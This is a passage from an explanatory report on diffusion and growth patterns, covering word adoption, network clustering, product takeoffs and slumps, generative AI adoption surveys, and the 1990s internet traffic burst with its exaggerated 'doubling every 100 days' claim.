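Among the 852 words that needed only one curve, more than 95 percent had an α below 1, and the most common value was 0.43. The result is strong for smoothly growing words, but they make up only 4 percent of the original list. The abrupt jumps often had outside causes. For example, use of a red circle emoji jumped in September 2017, probably because a smartphone update made it easier to type.

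The equation also has no upper limit, and Watanabe fitted it to the whole period of growth, so a word that grew exponentially and then approached a limit could have a low α. This seems to affect words that needed two curves, whose most common α was about 0.75 in the first part and 0.23 in the second. The Japanese word for smartphone grew almost exponentially until August 2009 and more slowly after that. But approaching a limit probably doesn't explain the whole result, because about 90 percent of words in an earlier analysis fitted a version of the equation without a fixed limit.

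Watanabe's choice of Wikipedia entries could bias the results in either direction. Words that failed to catch on are missing, and Watanabe suspects that including them would raise the share with linear growth. But Wikipedia also covers many niche topics, such as specialist terms and minor celebrities. Their median α was 0.19, compared with 0.45 for topics with wide public appeal, so everyday vocabulary may show growth closer to exponential. Google search data in English, Spanish and Japanese gave typical α values between 0.45 and 0.59, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to Japanese blogs.

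Watanabe's explanation is that people who know a word increasingly use it with each other instead of introducing it to outsiders. In the model, the chance that someone's next contact is with an outsider is

Q ÷ (Q + γk)

where Q is the number of outsiders within reach, k is the number of informed people they know, and γ is the topic's "inwardness". Suppose Q is 10 and γ is 5. Someone who knows two informed people makes half of their new contacts with outsiders, but someone who knows 18 makes only a tenth with them. Because k grows steadily over time, recruitment falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, as it does for handsets.

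Then α is 1 − γ/Q, or 0.5 in this example. This result depends on the unrealistic assumption that each newcomer takes over all of their recruiter's informed contacts. Watanabe also notes that some words may spread without recruitment. Use of the names of new city districts grew almost linearly, perhaps because people adopted them independently when they needed to write an address.

### When friends share the same friends

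Even people who want to tell outsiders may not know any. If your friends mostly know each other, the people they could tell have probably already heard from you. This overlap between contacts, called clustering, can turn exponential growth into power-law growth.

Suppose everyone has eight contacts and tells all of them a rumour one week after hearing it. In the first case, contacts overlap as little as possible, so each new listener passes the rumour to seven people who have not heard it. In the second, people live on a grid and know only their eight nearest neighbours. In the third, they live along a single street and know four people on each side.

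| Weeks | No overlap | Grid | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 65 | 25 | 17 |
| 3 | 457 | 49 | 25 |
| 5 | 22,409 | 121 | 41 |
| 10 | 377 million | 441 | 81 |

Everyone is equally talkative in all three cases. On the grid, only people at the edge of the informed area can tell anyone new, and the edge grows more slowly than the area. The number of people who have heard the rumour therefore rises roughly with the square of time. On the street, the edge never grows, so the rumour reaches eight new people every week.

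Real social networks lie between these cases, because most people have some distant contacts. A student who moves to another city can carry the rumour to a place where nobody has heard it. With enough such moves, new local outbreaks begin faster than old ones run out of listeners, and growth can become exponential again. Researchers have long argued that innovations also spread from large cities to smaller towns, which would help them spread beyond their first neighbourhood. *Urban hierarchy and spatial diffusion over the innovation life cycle* (2022) examines both this route and the effect of distance, using individual invitations sent throughout the life of a social media platform.

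Local contacts slow growth a little even without clustering. *A Generalized Bass Model for Product Growth in Networks* (2016) places buyers on a random network where everyone has the same number of contacts, and finds that adoption is slower than in the ordinary Bass model. If everyone has eight contacts, the average early adopter has only about six left to persuade, because each link that has passed on the product connects two adopters. Early growth is still exponential, but about a quarter slower. Clustering slows growth more, because the number of people left to persuade keeps falling as each group fills with adopters.

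Recruitment declined similarly on the social network Friendster. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (2013) used the order in which people joined to study links between earlier and later users, and found that a user's potential to bring in newcomers fell over time. This fits the idea that members were running out of friends to recruit, although later members may also have been less enthusiastic from the start.

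Clustering can help products that people adopt only after several friends have done so. *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks* describes tight communities as traps for ordinary spread, but notes that some behaviour depends on repeated exposure. A messaging app may need three friends in the same group before it is useful, and scattered users would never have those friends on the app. Clustering may have helped Facebook on its first campuses, though it would have slowed the spread if the company had stayed there.

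Neither the handset records nor the blog counts include friendships, so the size of clustering's effect on those growth curves is unknown.

### Broadcasts and chains of sharing

Many things become popular without spreading far from person to person. If a celebrity posts a video to ten million followers, the number of viewers depends mainly on the size of that audience. Growth is fastest right after the post and then slows, with no early exponential stage.

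Goel and colleagues measured the difference in their Twitter study, which covered 622 million items. For each cascade, they calculated the average number of steps between pairs of people who posted the item. If 100 people all copy one account, the average is about 2. If the item passes along a chain of 100 people, the average is about 34.

The average was usually low, even for the most popular items. A cascade's size depended mostly on its largest single broadcast. But cascades varied a lot, and some of every size spread through many generations of sharing. Viral hits were about one in a million.

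Links on Twitter take no effort to share, and people lose interest in them within days. Services that rely on members' invitations can produce much longer chains. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues studied chains of sign-ups at LinkedIn in *Global Diffusion via Cascading Invitations* (2015). *When Your Friends Become Sellers* (2019) found a more extreme case at Beidian, a Chinese shopping site whose users sell to their friends. A single tree of invitations contained more than 7.5 million people, or 65 percent of all users. About 80 percent of Beidian's users belonged to trees of at least 10,000 people, compared with 10 percent at LinkedIn.

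However, long chains do not guarantee exponential growth. The average distance between members of LinkedIn's largest trees was more than 15 steps, far more than a broadcast could produce, yet Leskovec's slides describe the network's growth as quadratic. Growth is exponential only if each generation of members recruits at the same pace as the one before, and a chain can become very long while that pace is falling.

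## How long did past products take to take off?

Household products launched in the United States after the Second World War took six years on average to take off. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis calculated this in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), the first study to analyse the takeoff itself. They found that managers had little idea when a takeoff might come, and that many did not know successful products usually had one. The managers' sales forecasts tended to be straight lines, much like the guesses in the savings experiments.

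### Finding the elbow

In the takeoff year, sales rose by more than 400 percent on average. On a chart, the sales line bends like an elbow, from nearly flat to steep.

Golder and Tellis identified takeoff using a threshold for percentage sales growth that gets lower as a product's existing sales get larger. A fixed percentage wouldn't work, because a gadget that goes from 1,000 sales to 3,000 has tripled its sales but still reached almost nobody, while a product that already sells 500,000 a year may take off with a much smaller percentage increase. A product takes off in the first year that its growth crosses the threshold. They used the same rule for every product, and it identified the takeoff correctly in over 90 percent of their categories.

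For the 16 categories launched after the war, average penetration at takeoff was 1.7 percent, and the price had fallen to 63 percent of its launch level.

A threshold like this can also give a takeoff date for a product that grows at a steady rate. Suppose the threshold is 100 percent growth from a base of 100,000 sales and 50 percent from a base of 500,000. A product that starts at 1,000 sales and grows by 60 percent every year will fail the test for more than a decade, then pass it in about year 14, even though its growth rate never changed. Evidence of a break in growth therefore has to come from the size of the jump, not from the takeoff date alone.

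### Why smooth models miss the elbow

The 1.7 percent is a share of all households, while the adoption models use shares of eventual adopters. In the Bass model, sales of real household goods accelerated fastest when 12 to 20 percent of eventual adopters had bought. 1.7 percent of households would be at least 12 percent of eventual adopters only if no more than about 14 percent of households ever bought the product.

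Successful household goods usually reach far more homes. *Growing, Growing, Gone* (Golder and Tellis, 2004) covers 30 product categories. On average, sales first fell at 34 percent penetration, about half the eventual level. These averages imply that about 68 percent of households eventually bought. If so, 1.7 percent of households is only 2.5 percent of eventual adopters, and the gap is still large when measured as a share of eventual adopters instead of all households.

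Some of the gap arises because the threshold is based on percentage growth, which can be high when sales are small, while the moment of fastest acceleration depends on the number of extra units sold. The Bass model can also produce a long wait. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, a product takes just over five years to reach 2.5 percent of its eventual adopters, which is close to the measured average.

It can't produce the jump with these values. In the Bass model, sales grow fastest at launch, and from one year to the next they can multiply by at most

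e^(q − p)

For that product the limit is 1.65, or growth of 65 percent. Fivefold growth in one year requires q − p to be at least 1.6, more than three times that product's value. Adoption would then go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in under three years, but real products grew for much longer than that after takeoff.

The average jump may exaggerate the conflict, because a few products with tiny sales in the year before takeoff could pull it up. Launching in only a few cities could also hold down early sales and make the later rise look steeper. Still, it would take many such cases to turn typical growth of 65 percent into an average of over 400 percent.

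Researchers could overlook the elbow because they often used sales data only from the takeoff onwards. The model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* predicted the size and timing of peak sales well when Bass applied it to past data. The peak comes years after the elbow, so a smooth curve can fit the peak well and still miss the beginning.

### What sets it off?

Many products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100. Shoppers might treat these round numbers as limits, so that many start buying around the same time when the price falls below one of them. But these prices aren't adjusted for inflation, and $500 was a much bigger expense in 1950 than in 1990.

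Falling prices can bring in buyers, but rising sales can also bring down prices, because making products in volume is cheaper. Golder and Tellis acknowledged that their results have this problem. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* puts more weight on quality. In this account, the first versions of a product are primitive and sell poorly. Sales take off after new firms enter the market and improve the product, perhaps cutting prices too. Hybrid corn fits this explanation well, since Southern farmers had to wait for breeders to develop suitable seed.

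Network effects may explain some takeoffs, including part of the fax boom. They are unlikely to be the general cause, because a refrigerator is just as useful to its owner whether or not anyone else has one.

Golder and Tellis predicted takeoffs with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product will take off in a given year if it hasn't already. The main predictors were price, year of launch and market penetration. Predictions made at launch had an expected average error of 1.9 years, which is accurate enough to help decide whether to plan for two years of losses or eight. Golder and Tellis considered this a tremendous improvement on assuming six years for every product.

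Predictions made one year ahead were off by an average of 1.2 years. This is longer than the lead time, so a company could not rely on the model when deciding whether to expand its factory next year.

### Growth, then a slump

In *Growing, Growing, Gone*, sales of the typical product grew by 45 percent a year for eight years, or about twentyfold in total. Sales then fell by 15 percent and stayed below their earlier peak for five years. Products with the largest jumps at takeoff tended to have the largest falls. Leisure products grew faster than others but for fewer years.

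The slump began at about half of the eventual penetration, where the logistic curve and many Bass curves put peak sales. These smooth models therefore predict the end of the growth period much better than they predict takeoff. They do not predict the recovery that often follows, partly because they count only first purchases. Total sales can rise again when owners replace old machines or buy a second one.

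In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis looked for slumps in sales of ten products in 19 countries between 1950 and 2008. The products included dishwashers, freezers, personal computers and DVD players. A slump had to last at least two years and be at least 10 percent deep. On average, the slumps began about nine years after takeoff.

| | Kitchen and laundry products | Information and entertainment products |
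|---|---|---|
| Had a slump | 99% | 88% |
| Years from takeoff to slump | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Penetration when the slump began | 33% | 26% |
| Fall in the first year | 10% | 17% |
| Years to pass the old peak, if sales recovered | 8.5 | 6.6 |

Sales slumped in 148 of the 156 combinations of product and country, and later passed their old peak in 120 of those. The average depth was 29 percent. Under a stricter definition, which requires a slump to be at least 20 percent deep and end in a full recovery, only 46 percent of the combinations had one.

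In this sample, a fall in sales after nine years of growth usually didn't mean that the market was full, though a forecaster might reasonably have thought so. Penetration kept rising during a slump, from an average of 31 percent at the start to 41 percent at recovery, because lower sales still add new owners. A chart of penetration could therefore hide a slump that put factories out of business.

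Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested three explanations. One is a "chasm" between enthusiasts and ordinary buyers, who have different needs and pay little attention to each other's purchases. Another is recession. German dishwasher sales, for example, peaked in 1973 and fell when the economy contracted in 1974. The third is technological change, which can make people wait for a better version. The results supported chasms as an explanation for electronics, recessions for kitchen and laundry goods, and technological change for both.

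The evidence for chasms is indirect. The researchers checked whether a product's sales slumped at similar levels of penetration in different countries, but did not observe whether enthusiasts and ordinary buyers talked to each other. Slumps at similar levels could also happen because sellers ran out of wealthy households.

The model predicted the start of slumps in recent products with an average error of 2.4 years. In this test on past data, the model used information that no forecaster would have had in advance, such as the state of the economy in each year. The measure of technological change also weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. A real forecast would probably have been less accurate.

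### Has adoption sped up?

Products launched before the Second World War took 18 years to take off, three times as long as those launched after it. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, which covered 430 combinations of product and country from 16 products and 31 countries, also found that takeoff times were getting shorter, and that they were converging across countries. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway, and the differences between countries were partly due to wealth and culture.

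The pre-war average may reflect the period as much as the products. Products launched in the 1920s had to find buyers during the Great Depression and then a war. The average can also fall because the mix of products changes. Suppose kitchen appliances always take eight years to take off and electronics always take four. If appliances go from 80 percent of launches to 20 percent, the average falls from 7.2 years to 4.8, although neither kind takes off any faster. *Global Takeoff of New Products* found that the launch date mattered as well as the type of product, so the changing mix is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

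Data covering two centuries show much longer delays. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. An earlier version of the study (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years.

These delays cover the time before a technology reaches a country, while the six years begin once a product is on sale there. The starting point makes a large difference for hybrid corn in Iowa, which took 18 years to reach 10 percent of its ceiling counting from Donald Jones's production method, but 12 counting from the first seed sales.

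In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that the time between a product's development and its launch was long. Products with a longer wait had weaker outside influence in the Bass model and took longer to reach peak sales. Forecasters can know the length of this wait at launch, before they have any sales figures, and using it considerably improved early forecasts.

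*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work of Comin and his colleagues to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average delay was 41 years. It fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

The researchers infer a technology's arrival date in a country from the shape of its growth. In a simple form of their model, the logarithm of use is

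a + bt + c × ln(age)

where t is the calendar year, age is the number of years since the technology reached the country, and a, b and c are constants. The percentage growth rate is then b + c/age, so it falls as the technology gets older. This is power-law growth, like that of new handsets, with a steady exponential trend added. If b is 0.02 and c is 2, a technology growing by 22 percent a year arrived about ten years ago, and one growing by 7 percent arrived about 40 years ago. The full model also takes account of income and other differences between countries, since a boom could make a technology look younger than it is.

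Some of the fall to 15 years is almost unavoidable. In 2025, the longest delay anyone could measure for a technology invented in 2000 was 25 years. Suppose delays have always been spread evenly across countries from zero to 50 years, with an average of 25. A researcher in 2025 would find the technology only in countries with delays of up to 25 years, and their average delay would be 12.5 years. Adoption would seem twice as fast because the slower countries were not yet in the data.

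Studies of takeoff have the same problem. A study published in 1997 could not include an 18-year wait for a product launched in 1985. A simple average of completed waits leaves out products that have not taken off yet, which hazard models can account for.

Adoption has probably sped up, since studies that measure adoption time differently found the same direction of change, and the fall from 18 years to six is large. How much it has sped up is much less certain. A country can also start using a technology early but use little of it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. They cite earlier work showing that S-curves often fit badly when researchers measure how much people use a technology instead of how many people have it.

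### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other material on request, has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the three using American surveys with similar questions. They measured each technology's spread from what they considered its first mass-market product. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) gives how many years each technology took to reach about 40 percent adoption.

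| | Start date | Years to about 40% | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1981, IBM PC | 12 | 66% after 20 years |
| Internet | 1995, open to commercial traffic | 5 | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 2 | 62% after 3.5 years |

If anything, the start dates make the older technologies look faster. Counting from 1977, when three popular computers went on sale, would add four years to the PC's time. The internet's start date is 1995, though it already had tens of thousands of connected machines in the 1980s. AI could also have an earlier start date, but even counting from 2018, it would have taken only about as long as the internet did.

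Cost explains much of the difference. In 1984 a computer was expensive, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. Most people could try ChatGPT free on a device they already owned. At work, where employers often paid for the equipment, early use was similar, with 25 percent of workers using a computer in 1984 and about 27 percent using generative AI in 2024. Outside work, about a third of adults used AI, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. AI's fast start depended partly on the earlier, slower spread of computers, phones and the internet.

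Bick and colleagues first estimated that 39.4 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had adopted generative AI in August 2024. Their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now puts the figure for that quarter at 44.6 percent. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* uses 45 percent for late 2024 and concludes that AI was also adopted faster at work than the PC was. The revision raised the estimate by about as much as adoption actually grew in two quarters.

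Adoption then rose to 54.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. This growth was closer to linear than exponential, with gains of 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points a quarter. The ratio of users to non-users doubled over the 21 months the survey covers. If it had grown at the same rate in the 21 months between ChatGPT's release and the first survey, 29 percent of adults would have been using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out. Adoption must have grown much faster before the survey began, so the series does not cover the takeoff.

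Recent estimates vary widely, because surveys count different things.

| People or firms surveyed | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Used an AI platform in the past week | May 2026 | 65% |
| Adults aged 18–64 | Use generative AI at work or elsewhere | Second quarter of 2026 | 62% |
| Adults | Ever use AI chatbots | February 2026 | 49% |
| Workers | Use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
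| Firms | Have adopted AI | End of 2025 | 18% |

The weekly figure, from PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), rose from 52 percent in February to 65 percent in May. Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America May 2026* (2026) gives a sample of about 1,000 adults, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But the result is hard to reconcile with the others, because weekly users should be fewer than all users and this survey includes people over 64, who use AI less.

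The chatbot figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which gives 33 percent for 2024. Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the 16-point increase is only a rough measure of growth. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 12 to 23 percent.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) brings together the figures for workers and firms. Employees can start using a chatbot without any decision by their company, so many workers may use AI in firms that report no adoption. A count of firms also gives a small shop as much weight as a large employer.

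Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users in 2026 said they used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. If 62 percent of working-age adults are users, about 15 percent of all working-age adults use it daily. These surveys may also miss people who use AI inside other software without noticing. Bick and colleagues asked only people who had heard of generative AI whether they used it, and counted those who hadn't heard of it as non-users.

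Surveys give conflicting results on whether use at work is still growing. The Stanford lab lists two that show it rising towards 50 percent and one that shows a decrease. Firms in most of the seven countries covered expected their use of generative AI to fall. Sales of earlier products slumped, so a temporary fall would not be surprising, but the surveys count users rather than purchases.

### The launches that never took off

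Computers and the internet are natural comparisons for AI because they succeeded, and the studies of takeoff are also biased toward successes. Golder and Tellis described a pattern in successful products, and Chandrasekaran and Tellis measured time from takeoff partly to avoid products that "simply failed". They also noted that sales databases seem to add a product only after it has reached the mass market or some minimum level of sales, so a product that sold badly for three years and disappeared might never enter the data.

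The six-year average therefore covers only products that did take off, so it doesn't measure the chance that a new one will. To see how much this matters, suppose that a product that will eventually take off has a one-in-six chance of doing so each year, which gives an average wait of six years. The table shows the chance that a product will ever take off if it hasn't yet.

| Years on sale without a takeoff | If all launches eventually succeed | If half succeed | If one in ten succeeds |
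|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 100% | 25% | 4% |
| 12 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

A manager who knew only the published average might keep a product going after six years because its takeoff seemed due. But if half of all launches fail, the odds by then are three to one against it ever taking off. The longer a product goes without taking off, the more likely it is to be one of the failures, and this pattern can't be seen in a sample that leaves failures out.

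Chandrasekaran and Tellis used a statistical model that allows for events that never happen, and estimated that 11 percent of electronics slumps would never end in a full recovery. Researchers could use the same kind of model to estimate the share of products that never take off, but they would need data that include products that failed.

None of these takeoff studies gives that share. The high failure rates on Twitter and other online platforms are a poor guide to how often appliances fail, because posting a link is free. A company that builds a factory for a new appliance has usually tested the appliance first, so appliances probably fail much less often. To measure the rate, researchers would have to list every product launched in a given year, perhaps from old trade magazines, and find out what happened to each one.

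## Was the rise of the internet and digital information as sudden as it seemed?

Internet traffic in the United States roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, except in 1995 and 1996, when it grew about a hundredfold in two years. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates the traffic on American backbones, the long-distance networks that connect local ones, up to 2000, and *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko) adds a figure for 2001. The table gives their estimates for each December, beside the traffic that yearly doubling from 1994 would have produced. A terabyte is a million megabytes.

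| Year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Yearly doubling from 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 65 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 260 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1,040 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 2,090 |

Traffic on the internet backbones doubled every year until the end of 1994, then about every 112 days until the end of 1996, and then every 11 to 13 months until 2001. Although growth slowed again after 1996, traffic stayed well above its earlier trend. At the end of 1996 the backbones carried 23 times as much as they would have if traffic had kept doubling yearly, a level they would otherwise have reached in the middle of 2001.

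Good measurement stopped just as the burst began. The figures up to 1994 come from NSFNET, a government-funded backbone that closed in April 1995. For later years, Coffman and Odlyzko pieced together statistics from exchange points, company statements and network maps. Their results do not always agree. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) puts traffic in mid-1996 at 1,800 terabytes a month, more than their figure for that December. They also assumed that other backbones carried little in 1994. Even if those had carried as much as NSFNET, traffic would still have grown 46-fold in two years, compared with fourfold under yearly doubling.

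A second series, which *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) credits to Sumits, rises less abruptly. Traffic tripled in 1994, then grew 5.8-fold in 1995, eightfold in 1996 and fourfold in 1997, before slowing to a little more than doubling. The series is only a partial check because its early data probably have the same origin as Coffman and Odlyzko's. Its yearly totals for 1990 and 1991 are almost exactly 12 times their monthly figures.

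### What changed in 1995 and 1996

Coffman and Odlyzko give four related causes. Web browsers became easy enough for people without technical training to use. Subscribers to older online services such as America Online and CompuServe began to use the internet. Web pages with pictures replaced plain text, which raised each connected user's data rate from a few hundred bits per second to a few thousand. Flat-rate plans encouraged people to stay online longer.

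The effects of these causes multiply. Ten times the data per minute, three times the minutes per user and three times the users would make 90 times the traffic, though nobody has precise figures for each factor. Minutes per user probably grew less than threefold at first. America Online's customers tripled their time online, but over the year and a half before the 1998 paper, which was mostly after the burst.

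Such growth could not last, partly because a subscriber could switch from text to pictures only once. Supply also limited it. The internet could grow so fast because it borrowed lines from a telephone network that carried roughly 2,000 times as much traffic in 1994. By 1997 equipment makers and local phone companies could not keep up, according to engineers whose memories Odlyzko collected in *off-topic*, a 2010 message to a network operators' mailing list.

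The web was growing quickly well before total traffic jumped. *Web Growth Summary* (1996) puts the web's share of NSFNET traffic at 0.5 percent in June 1993, 2.2 percent that December and 16 percent in December 1994. Combined with the traffic estimates, these shares mean that web traffic grew about 14-fold in 1994, while total traffic only doubled. If the web had kept growing at that rate and all other traffic had doubled each year, the total would have reached about 590 terabytes by the end of 1996. That is nine times what steady doubling would have produced, and more than a third of the actual total.

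Much of the jump could therefore have happened without any change in the web's own growth rate, because a small, fast-growing part became large enough to drive the growth of the total. A forecaster who projected the parts separately might have predicted the jump, but the same method would soon have been badly wrong. It gives more than 100,000 terabytes for the end of 1998, at least 13 times the real figure.

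Other measures show no burst. Traffic from the internet to the University of Waterloo in Canada, where people were already well connected, grew about fivefold between November 1994 and November 1996, close to its usual pace. The number of machines on the internet grew from 3.9 million in October 1994 to 16.1 million in January 1997, about two doublings in 27 months. Kurzweil's example of steady growth was a count of machines like these, which would not have shown the burst in traffic.

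### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The Associated Press reported this as the government's own statement. Odlyzko (2010) later traced the department's figure to a 1997 paper by the internet company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. Inktomi's data ended in 1996. The figure was about right for the two years of the burst, but growth had slowed to an annual doubling more than a year before the department published it.

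Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that this rate would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. Shared among 500 million users, that would have been 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

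Odlyzko (2010) explained on the mailing list that when UUNET's executives talked about growth from 1997 to 2001, they usually meant the capacity of their own network, or how much data it could carry. The press and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither man noticed. O'Dell distinguished the two in late 2000, writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

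Network capacity can grow much faster than traffic. On the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew about 20-fold between May 1996 and February 2001 (88 percent a year), while capacity grew about 100-fold (165 percent a year). JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998 and announced that afternoon use had already risen close to the new limit, but its daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third.

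Some engineers have defended the people at UUNET. Jessica Yu remembered the claim as an estimate for UUNET's own traffic, based on statistics from a limited period, and thought it unfair to assume that anyone had meant to mislead the public. Another engineer, who signed as jy (2010), suggested that a backlog of new connections might have caused a short spike, and considered doubling in nine to 12 months reasonable for the time.

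The claim persisted partly because outsiders had little data to check it against. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, noted in 2001 that there had been no real traffic data since NSFNET closed. Newcomers at small companies believed the claim because their own traffic was growing rapidly, in one case a thousandfold in two years. Experienced engineers at large networks knew by the late 1990s that it was false, but many kept quiet, out of loyalty to a small profession or because the claim helped them get money for equipment. AT&T's internet service told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year until Odlyzko, an AT&T researcher, corrected its managers at the end of 2000.

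Even people with good data repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said this of the exchange's own traffic. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* compares the remark with the exchange's statistics for the previous year, which show a doubling time of more than 200 days.

### The fibre glut

Companies laid fibre-optic cable for the growth they expected. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, said that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that this proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand. Telecom shares crashed that year, when investors realised that capacity far exceeded traffic. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) repeats Odlyzko's estimate, given to *The Economist*, that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion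 elsewhere.

Coffman and Odlyzko found no sign of the sudden slowdown in internet traffic that some analysts blamed for the crash. At the Australian phone company Telstra, for example, internet traffic almost exactly doubled each year between November 1997 and November 2000. Investors had been wrong about the growth rate for years before the crash.

It is harder to say how much of the overbuilding the 100-day claim caused, because cheap money and competition for customers also encouraged building. Empty cables are also weak evidence of waste, because a network needs plenty of spare capacity to give users the quick responses they want. Abilene, a network built for American universities, used about 4 percent of its capacity in April 2001, and Coffman and Odlyzko did not consider such low use inefficient.

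The industry had made the opposite mistake a few years earlier. Around 1990, phone companies and their suppliers expected demand to grow at about the pace of voice calls, or 10 percent a year. They didn't foresee the burst of growth that followed, and then many expected it to continue. They might have learned from the history of modems. The number of modems in America grew by 60 percent a year in the late 1960s, a rate that would have produced 200 billion by 2000, but growth then slowed to about 30 percent.

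Yearly doubling was a much better forecast of internet traffic over the next few years. At the end of 1997, the internet carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month, while long-distance voice calls in the United States came to 40,000 terabytes a month. If internet traffic doubled every year and voice grew by 8 percent a year, the two would be equal in about four years. Coffman and Odlyzko predicted in 1998 that data would overtake voice around 2002. By the end of 2001, the internet carried 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes a month, compared with 53,000 for voice at the end of 2000.

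But they also extended their rate too far. They proposed yearly doubling as a "Moore's Law" for data traffic, like the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and saw good reasons for it to last until about 2010. In the series credited to Sumits, traffic grew about 180-fold between 2000 and 2010, while yearly doubling would have meant roughly 1,000-fold growth. Growth was down to 29 percent in 2014. At internet exchange points, *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) measured growth of 23.4 percent in 2023 and 16.9 percent in 2024. Apart from the burst, the long record looks more sub-exponential than steadily exponential.

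### How digital storage took over

Internet traffic was a small part of all the information that people stored and sent. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies, from vinyl records to mobile phones, between 1986 and 2007. Hilbert and López revised some of the results in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012).

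| Capacity | Yearly growth, first estimate | Yearly growth, revised | Doubling time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Storage | 23% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 7% | 10 years |

These are averages over 21 years, so they would hide a two-year burst. Telecommunication also includes telephone calls, which grew far more slowly than internet traffic. According to *Growth in the "New Economy"*, internet bandwidth in 1998 equalled only about 2 percent of the bandwidth in use between the offices of America's large local phone companies, so its growth hardly affected the total.

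Digital storage overtook analogue storage quickly. Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain* reported that 75 percent of stored information was still analogue in 2000, mostly on video cassettes. By 2007, 94 percent was digital. The ratio of digital to analogue storage rose from 1 to 3 to about 16 to 1, a 47-fold increase in seven years, or 73 percent a year.

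If the ratio of digital to analog storage grew at a constant rate, digital storage would have matched analog storage in 2002. History of Information's *The Digital Age Begins When Total Digital Storage Capacity Overtakes Total Analog Capacity* also dates the crossover to 2002. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because that date may itself be an interpolation between the estimates for 2000 and 2007.

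A better test is to extend the same rate backwards, which puts the digital share at 0.7 percent in 1993 and 0.015 percent in 1986. The world stored about 2.6 million terabytes in 1986, so all digital devices together would have held only about 400. Hard disk makers shipped 76,000 terabytes in 1995 alone. If they had shipped as little as 400 in 1986, shipments would have had to grow by about 80 percent a year in between. That seems too high, even allowing for makers selling more disks each year, because the amount of data that fitted on a given area of disk grew by only about 30 percent a year until 1991. The 400 terabytes would also have had to include older disks, floppy disks and computer tapes.

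The comparison is rough, because Hilbert and López count bytes after compression. Still, digital storage probably had a larger share in 1986 than a constant growth rate would imply, which means its odds grew more slowly at first and faster later. The history of hard disks also suggests an acceleration, since their density was doubling about every year by the late 1990s. The takeover therefore seems to have been sudden both because growth really accelerated and because shares tend to change fastest near 50%.

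In 2007, most stored information was digital, but little more than a quarter of the information sent through broadcasting and two-way telecommunication was. Telecommunication was 99.9 percent digital, but broadcasting delivered nearly 30 times as much information, about 1.9 billion terabytes, and only a quarter of that was digital.

### More data, but how much more use?

Hilbert and López measured the capacity of storage devices, so a film copied onto a million disks counts a million times, and a disk that nobody opens counts as much as one in daily use. Roger Bohn, an expert on technology management, told Science News in *The numbers prove it* that it gets "harder and harder to get more bits into the same brains and eyeballs".

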